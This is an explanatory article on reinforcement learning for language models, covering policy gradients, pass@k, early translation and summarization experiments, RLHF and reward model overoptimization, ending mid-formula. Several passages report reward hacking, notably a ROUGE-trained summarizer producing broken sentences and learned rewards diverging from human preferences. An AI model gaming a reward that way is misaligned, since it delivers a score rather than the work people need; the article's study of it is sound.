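# Reinforcement learning for large language models: when it began to improve capability, and why

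## How does reinforcement learning train a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, one of the ways to train such a network, the model writes outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For several years developers used the method mostly to make chatbots helpful and polite. From late 2024 they credited it with large gains in mathematics and programming, and later in long tasks with tools. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), AI companies spent most of their computing power on plain text prediction before 2024, then shifted a growing share to later training stages over that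 year. It is still disputed how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the underlying models improved over the same period and began to write far longer answers.

### What comes before it

Training starts with pretraining. A network with random weights processes trillions of tokens of text, and at each position the algorithm raises the probability the network gives to the token that came next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) ranks this as the most compute-intensive stage. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question.

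Many developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected text such as mathematics and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released every checkpoint and dataset from its training (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the stages for the reasoning version as pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, SFT on worked reasoning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

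Training stages with different names can share the same objective. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later stages for OLMo 2 1B, a small model of the preceding generation, and records what each one optimizes. Mid-training and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the standard measure of how poorly a model predicted the next token, but SFT counts only the tokens of the answer. The reinforcement learning stages instead use a policy gradient, explained below. They start from the weights that the earlier stages produced, so a score measured after reinforcement learning also reflects all the earlier training.

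### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of that name from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to follow a single training step. For a variant called R1-Zero, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

Each training step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 answers to each question, choosing every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and they call each complete output a rollout. The prompt template contains an instruction to write the reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. R1-Zero's rollouts could run to 32,768 tokens, and DeepSeek later doubled the limit.

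A program then scores all 512 rollouts. It compares the final answer to each mathematics problem with the known answer, and runs the code for each programming problem against test cases. It also checks that the reasoning is inside the required tags. The resulting score is the reward. This process does not grade the reasoning itself or use worked solutions.

Next the algorithm compares each rollout's score with the average score for answers to the same question. The difference is called the advantage. It is large for a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, and small for a correct answer to an easy question. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored rollouts.

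In practice, sampling and updating are separate jobs. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so most updates used text from a slightly older version of the model.

### The formula

What the algorithm tries to raise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π_θ(y | x)

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a prompt and y for a rollout. The policy π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ writes y when it receives x, and r(x, y) is the reward. E means the average over prompts and rollouts, so J is the mean reward the model would get over unlimited attempts at the training prompts with its weights fixed. Many implementations subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy diverges from a reference model, typically a copy saved before reinforcement learning began.

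Raising J requires its gradient, the direction of change in the weights along which J climbs fastest. There is an obstacle. The reward comes from a program that looks at finished text, and calculus offers no way to differentiate through a test suite or through the random choice of a token. The way around it is that the weights affect J only through the probabilities of the rollouts. Using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, one gets

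∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient, in the form known as REINFORCE, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it as the direction in weight space that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a score for how good that output was. Since the probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm turns it into a sum over tokens, and every token's term is multiplied by the same score. A faulty reasoning step in a rollout that reaches the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the faulty steps from the sound ones.

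In practice, algorithms replace the reward r with the advantage, A = r − b, where b is a baseline such as the average reward on that prompt. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and the reward is 1 or 0, a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy. Wang and colleagues show that it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities add up to 1 and the baseline terms cancel. PPO and GRPO, the two best-known algorithms, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

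### How far this is from imitation

The SFT gradient and the policy gradient have almost the same form. Both average ∇log π_θ(y | x) times a multiplier, but SFT takes y from a fixed set of example answers and always uses a multiplier of 1, while reinforcement learning samples y from the model and uses the reward as the multiplier. Rejection fine-tuning, a method between the two, samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples has the same multiplier as REINFORCE with a right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. This plain form of reinforcement learning therefore trains a model to imitate its own correct answers.

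An example answer provides much more information than a reward. An answer of 500 tokens specifies 500 correct choices. A reward for a rollout of the same length is a single number, which measures how good the output was but doesn't show what it should have been.

One old argument for reinforcement learning is that errors compound when a model only learns to imitate. Understanding AI describes how Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to copy his play in a racing game. Ross drove well and stayed near the middle of the track, so his recordings held few examples of recovering from the edge. Once the network drifted a little, it had hardly any data on what to do, and it drifted further. A model that trains on its own attempts also gets training data from its own mistakes. Applying this argument to language models is an analogy, but a reasonable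 one, because each token in a long answer also builds on the previous ones. However, the model has to succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

### When a reward carries a signal

The strength of the training signal depends on how often the model already answers correctly. Suppose a question has a fixed list of possible answers. The network gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. The expected reward is then p. The correct answer turns up in a fraction p of samples, and raising its logit increases its log-probability at the rate 1 − p. Wrong answers earn 0, so they add nothing to the gradient. The gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is therefore p(1 − p). *LearnAlign*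 (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for the case with a baseline.

This peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The weak training signal is harmless near p = 1, where the model has little left to learn, but it is a serious problem near p = 0, where the model has the most room to improve.

A language model has no single logit for "the right answer", and many different chains of thought may lead to it, but the gradient still vanishes as one outcome becomes certain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that, under a boundedness assumption, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p_o, where p_o is the probability of the outcome that is becoming certain, whether success or error.

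The formula describes an average over infinitely many rollouts, but real training uses a handful. With n rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, a method that compares them gets no training signal from that group. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^n + (1 − p)^n. For groups of 16, the values are as follows.

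| Chance p of a correct answer | Gradient p(1 − p) | At least one success in 16 | Group with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | over 99.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |

If every one of the 32 questions in a training step the size of DeepSeek's had a success probability of p = 0.001, the 512 rollouts would produce an average of about 0.5 successes, and about 60% of such steps would produce none. At p = 0.2, the same step would produce about 102 successes on average, using roughly the same amount of compute.

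The gradient is weak at low p partly because of the choice of objective. GRPO divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which, as Mahrooghi and colleagues show, changes the factor from p(1 − p) to its square root. At p = 0.001, the factor is then about 0.03 instead of 0.001. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes the logarithm of p, which multiplies the gradient by 1/p. In the example above, this leaves a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 on the hardest questions. Reweighting doesn't help when a group has zero successes, and the estimator in that paper also returns zero in that case.

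Experiments agree with this picture fairly well. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second network to predict which questions would produce mixed groups, then trained the main model on those questions. On a pool of over 3 million mathematics problems, five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO with 28% to 64% fewer updates, on the same number of processors. Li and colleagues picked 1,000 of about 17,000 problems based only on p(1 − p). A model with 3 billion parameters then scored 65.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 65.8% after training on all the problems. With 7 billion parameters the gap was wider, 74.4% against 77.6%, so a problem's usefulness depends on more than its difficulty. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Olmo 3 developers apply a cruder version of the rule by discarding prompts that the model already solves too often.

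### Where the reward comes from

The policy gradient is calculated the same way whatever the source of the reward r. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, a second neural network, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, as in the mathematics and programming examples above.

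A model can also earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as one reason for using only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks in R1-Zero. For the full R1, it used rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

### Measuring a gain

Reward on the training prompts is a poor measure of ability, particularly when the reward is a prediction of human preferences. "Capability gain" here means a higher success rate on tasks whose results can be checked, so a friendlier tone does not count, even if people prefer it.

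The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, expected reward equals mean pass@1, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains pass@1 directly.

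The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success probability p and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

which is the formula for useful groups again, with k in place of n. The standard reference is Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Had every problem been equally hard, a success rate of 28.8% would have put pass@100 at practically 100%. The shortfall means that the average hid a wide spread, and among the paper's own examples are problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, a hundred attempts succeed at least once only 39% of the time.

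Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate into the formula gives a biased answer. With one correct answer in four samples, the formula puts pass@2 at 44%. Yet of the six possible pairs of those samples, three contain the correct one, which makes 50%. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

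1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They used n = 200. They also point out that pass@k presupposes something able to recognize the correct answer among the k, such as a set of tests, which a user who wants one answer may not have.

Training can change pass@1 and pass@100 by very different amounts. If it raises p on a problem from 0.1 to 0.8, pass@1 rises eightfold, but pass@100 barely changes because it was already above 99.99%. If it raises p from zero to 0.01, pass@1 rises by only one percentage point, while pass@100 rises from 0 to about 63%.

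## Why did reinforcement learning add little before 2020?

Researchers were already applying the policy gradient to translation and summarization in 2015. Their models were small by today's standards, and most had no general pretraining. Researchers first used supervised learning on pairs of texts, such as a German sentence and its English translation, to train each model to predict the second text one token at a time. They then refined the model with reinforcement learning.

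Reinforcement learning appealed to researchers because it addressed a mismatch between training and testing. Training scored single tokens, but researchers judged whole outputs with automatic metrics. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE is a similar metric for summaries, and its variant ROUGE-2 measures the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the summary. Both metrics count matching words and so have no gradient, but the policy gradient let researchers train on them directly. Researchers also hoped it would remedy the compounding errors of imitation, known in this literature as exposure bias.

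### Training on the metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from random weights. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 possible ten-word headlines, and a random network has practically no chance of writing a good one. Their method, MIXER, starts from a supervised model. It first applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, keeping the supervised loss for the rest, and then extends REINFORCE a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

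| Task (metric) | Supervised | Supervised, with own predictions as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The middle column shows results for a method that feeds the model some of its own predictions during training but uses no reward. On translation, it gains 2.4 points compared with MIXER's 3.0, so most of MIXER's gain was available without reinforcement learning. On headlines, it lowers the score, so MIXER's advantage there needs another explanation.

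The gains were also tied to the chosen metric. The supervised headline model scored 8.16 on BLEU. Training MIXER on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training it on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. If the headlines had become better, BLEU should have risen in both cases. Ranzato and colleagues report no human ratings that could show whether the headlines improved. The method was also hard to reuse. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found it very sensitive to the schedule for extending the part of each sequence trained with reinforcement learning, and to other settings.

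### Higher scores without better text

Google tested the idea on a much larger system and asked people to judge the result. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a translation model on reference translations until it stopped improving, then refined it using a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. For each sentence, they sampled 15 translations and subtracted their average reward from the reward for each, much as DeepSeek later did. They also kept a small weight on the supervised loss to stabilize training.

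After reinforcement learning, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French, averaged over eight models, and fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English to German. For the human evaluation, the team combined eight French models into one system, which scored 40.35 BLEU before reinforcement learning and 41.16 after it. Raters fluent in both languages graded translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average grade went from 4.46 before reinforcement learning to 4.44 after it.

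The raters could tell systems apart, since they gave an older phrase-based system 3.87 and human translators 4.82. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the flat result: too few sentences, too small a BLEU gain for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. With 500 sentences, the evaluation could well have missed a slight improvement. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, and even without it the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

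Some of the BLEU gain could also be obtained more easily, without reinforcement learning. When a model translates, a search procedure keeps several candidate sentences and picks the best by a scoring rule. Adjusting the rule for length and for coverage of the source sentence raised the supervised model from 30.3 to 31.4 on the French development set, but raised the reinforced model only from 32.0 to 32.2. This reduced the advantage of reinforcement learning from 1.7 points to 0.8.

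In summarization, scores on the ROUGE metric conflicted with readers' ratings. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on CNN and Daily Mail articles in three ways: with supervised learning, with a ROUGE reward, and with a mixture of both. Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
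|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, scored 50.00 against 41.58 for the supervised version, yet near its end it read "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." ROUGE counts matching words and does not measure whether they form sentences. This is an early and clear case of reward hacking. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

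The mixture did better than supervised training on every measure, including the human ratings, so reinforcement learning did help. The supervised loss kept the text close to natural language, roughly as the KL penalty does in later methods. But the mixture gained only about 0.3 points on each human scale, with no margin of error given. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, not far behind the mixture.

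### Does the reward matter at all?

A more damaging possibility was that the reward had little to do with the gains. If every output receives a reward of 1, REINFORCE should not improve a model, because the updates cancel on average. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this on a German–English translation model in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The supervised model's score of 30.31 BLEU rose to 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward.

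Their explanation is that training sharpened the output distribution by shifting probability toward tokens the model already preferred. A small example shows how a constant reward can do this. Suppose the model gives its favorite token a probability of 0.9. The favorite comes up in nine draws out of ten, and each time its logit rises by 0.1 times the step size. In the tenth draw, another token comes up and the favorite's logit falls by 0.9 times the step size. These changes average to zero, but training visits any one context only a few times, so in most contexts the favorite's logit only rises.

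Choshen and colleagues measured this sharpening in the model trained on the BLEU reward. The average entropy of its next-token distribution, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They also cite earlier work on text generators in which sharpening alone produced gains about as large as those from training against a learned reward.

Their other main claim is that reinforcement learning cannot fix an error if the right token starts too low in the model's ranking. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The right token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens in the model's initial top ten earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, the right token reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second. If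 it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. The model rarely draws such a token, and each time it draws a token with a reward of 1, that token becomes more probable.

In the actual translation model, the right token already ranked first in about two thirds of contexts and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. If the model behaves like the simulation, reinforcement learning could do little to correct about half of its errors.

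Choshen and colleagues also criticize minimum risk training (MRT), a popular alternative that samples several outputs and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that MRT does not maximize the expected reward. The proof is correct, but the flaw may matter little in practice. In their own example, MRT settles at an expected reward of 0.560, when the maximum is 0.563.

### The reply

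Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the earlier test had left the model nothing to learn from the reward. They ran reinforcement learning on a collection of translated talks in two settings. In one, the supervised model had already trained on the same talks. In the other, it had trained on a different collection, WMT15, and had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks.

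| Training after the supervised stage | Already trained on the talks | New to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the talks | n/a | 29.38 |

The right-hand column is strong evidence that the reward matters, and it also counts against sharpening as the explanation. In that setting, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any BLEU reward did, yet BLEU never rose above its starting value. A learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of only 0.09 BLEU. In the left-hand setting, sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, roughly halved the sharpening but barely changed BLEU.

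Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results weaken the claim about low-ranked tokens but do not refute it. Raising the temperature and adding a baseline each moved more of the reference tokens out of the lowest rank, so training can raise a token's rank. This does not show that training can find answers the model almost never samples, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that all these methods would fail from a random start. The mathematical objection to MRT also stands, although MRT produced the best reinforcement learning result in both settings.

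The two papers disagree about the effect of a constant reward on familiar data, where one found a gain of 0.4 points and the other practically none. They agree that the available gain there was about half a BLEU point with any reward. The larger gains under the change of domain warrant some caution, because the model was a very small Transformer with a low starting score. Its reward came from comparing outputs with reference translations, and training directly on those references worked better than any form of reinforcement learning. In 2025, experiments with random rewards reopened the same dispute for mathematics.

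### Three causes

Three things limited reinforcement learning before 2020: weak starting models, a vast space of possible outputs in which success was rare, and rewards that measured quality poorly. Nobody varied these one at a time, but the experiments provide some evidence of their separate effects.

Reinforcement learning could only reinforce outputs that the starting model sampled, and a translation model that has never learned a technical term will not sample it. General pretraining later supplied much of this missing knowledge, but translation models before 2020 had mostly learned from the same kind of sentence pairs that supplied the reward. More supervised training could therefore fix their frequent mistakes, and they sampled some correct translations too rarely for training to reinforce them.

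This also explains why better supervised models gained less from reinforcement learning. A 2019 review, *Neural Machine Translation*, describes the gains as isolated and difficult to repeat on newer architectures trained with back-translation, which creates extra sentence pairs by machine-translating text from the target language. There was at least one exception. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with extra single-language text and reported what was then the best result on a standard Chinese–English test, though it too describes the training as unstable.

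The size of the output space is a separate problem that remains even when the model is decent. Ranzato and colleagues put the perplexity of a good language model on one of their datasets at 50, which means it is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among about 50 equally likely words, compared with about 10,000 for a random model. For a ten-word headline, that cuts the effective number of options from 10^40 to about 10^17, still so many that a training run can sample only a tiny fraction. BLEU helps by giving partial credit to a translation with some matching words.

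Supervised training makes this search easier but also narrower. It concentrates probability on a few tokens, and the model seldom tries others because reinforcement learning then trains it on its own samples. Choshen and colleagues contrast text generation with the video games and simulated robots used in other reinforcement learning research, where an agent chooses among far fewer actions. They recommend borrowing exploration methods from that research, including sampling from a more varied policy than the one being trained.

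Neither of these problems explains why the summaries of Paulus and colleagues got worse. The optimization worked, raising the score by almost three points, so the fault was in the reward. Google's flat human ratings may have the same cause, but that evidence is weaker because the BLEU gain was so small.

Later translation systems changed the reward as well as the model. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) explains that many use learned metrics such as COMET-Kiwi, which is trained on professional translators' ratings and can score a translation without a reference. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines a learned metric with scores from a large language model and a check on terminology. Its successor, *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), uses a language model to grade accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately.

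When reinforcement learning starts from a large language model, the reward clearly affects the measured result. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) reports an average COMET score of 0.638 across six translation settings for a control with random rewards, and 0.748 for its best method, which rewards agreement among the model's own samples. COMET is an automatic metric, however, and better rewards have not entirely removed the old failure. Hunyuan-MT models became repetitive late in reinforcement learning, sometimes badly enough to threaten a collapse of training.

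## What did human feedback training improve?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model using predicted human judgments instead of automatic metrics such as ROUGE. Researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work between 2019 and 2022, on models that already had general pretraining. People strongly preferred the results, but scores on exams and other tests with checkable answers hardly rose, and some fell.

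### The procedure

RLHF usually has three stages. In the first, people write example answers to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on these examples (SFT) so that it already produces passable answers when reinforcement learning starts.

In the second, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If y_w is the answer a person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, training minimizes

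loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. Equal scores mean a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only differences matter, so the scores rank answers to a prompt, and no particular score means "correct".

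In the third stage, the model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, then raises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π_θ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

The second term, averaged over the model's own answers, is β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. This KL penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

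### From style to summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied an early version of human feedback training to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Labelers chose among four options, and some tasks used no demonstrations. Changing the style of a story took only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was physical description. Results were about the same with 20,000 comparisons.

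Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers judged accuracy quickly by checking for copying. On Reddit posts, the labelers picked the same option as the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and chance agreement was 25%.

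In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised the labelers more closely. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the feedback model's advantage over the supervised model came from its longer summaries. The feedback models also summarized news articles well without any training on news.

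Human feedback training was a clear improvement on the ROUGE experiments because readers noticed the difference. However, Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised baseline, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better data.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. The team started from GPT-3 at three sizes and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from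 OpenAI's customers.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning improved the outputs beyond what the demonstrations had achieved.

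The examples help explain such a large effect. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote a list of further story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, although it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. GPT-3 could often do the task, and training made it much more likely to try. (InstructGPT's own answer about the code was not quite right.)

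Some of the improvement was in accuracy. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of answers that an automatic grader judged both true and informative rose from 25% to 69% for the largest model. This gain depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and with an added instruction to decline to answer unless certain, the share rose only from 24% to 32%.

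### The cost on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at several standard tests. The table shows results for models with 175 billion parameters, given solved examples in the prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. Their F1 scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

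| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the losses by continuing some pretraining during reinforcement learning (last column). They added a term γ E[ log π_θ(x) ] to the objective, with x drawn from GPT-3's pretraining text, and combined its gradient with the PPO gradient at every update. They used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement learning rollout. This barely affected labelers' preferences. They call this version InstructGPT unless they specify otherwise.

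Recovery was less complete without solved examples in the prompt. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with PPO and recovered only to 15.2. But the SFT model had already dropped to 15.8, so imitating the demonstrations probably caused most of the decline.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, which sharply reduced the reward and still left scores below GPT-3's. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which rarely resemble the benchmarks, while pretraining text is far more varied.

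### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. The gap between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was far larger. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human test takers and GPT-3.5 around the 10th.

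Each prompt included solved questions with explanations, which favored the base model by showing it what kind of text to write. RLHF is most useful when the prompt has no such examples. The comparison also left out the essays and other free-response questions.

An average can also stay flat while some scores rise and others fall. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two versions of GPT-4 on 14 medical datasets and found that the base model scored 3–5% higher. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version was much better. Post-training also damaged calibration. The probabilities the base model assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but this was no longer true after post-training.

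### Why ability barely moved

A correct answer earned a higher reward only if correctness influenced the rater's choice. According to Ouyang and colleagues, about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is often no single right answer. They generally told labelers to skip tasks that required expertise the labelers lacked. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy. These rates were high enough to teach a model to follow an instruction, but a subtle error in a proof could easily go unpenalized. Checking results with a program avoids this problem on tasks where such a program exists.

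Instructions to labelers could also encourage unwanted behavior. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and suspected that this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that no accurate prediction was possible.

The KL penalty is a weaker explanation than it may seem. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward exactly is

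π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

so every answer's final probability depends on its starting probability. But InstructGPT used β = 0.02. At that value, a reward advantage of just 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^5, or about 148. The penalty slowed the policy's movement during a finite training run, but the objective itself left plenty of room for change.

A looser KL penalty or a longer run would not have helped much either. Human ratings of InstructGPT were poor both with no KL penalty and with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 2. Training the smallest model beyond the usual 256,000 rollouts brought no benefit, and doubling the number lowered its reading comprehension scores. The reward model was reliable only on text similar to what it had learned to judge, so developers had to stop training before the policy's outputs became too different from that text.

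### How a learned reward fails

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human judges. They trained several policies against an early reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries more at first, then less with further optimization, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

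Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. Its "gold" scores determined the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these pairs, optimized a policy against each proxy with PPO, and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold score followed

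R(d) = d(a − b log d)

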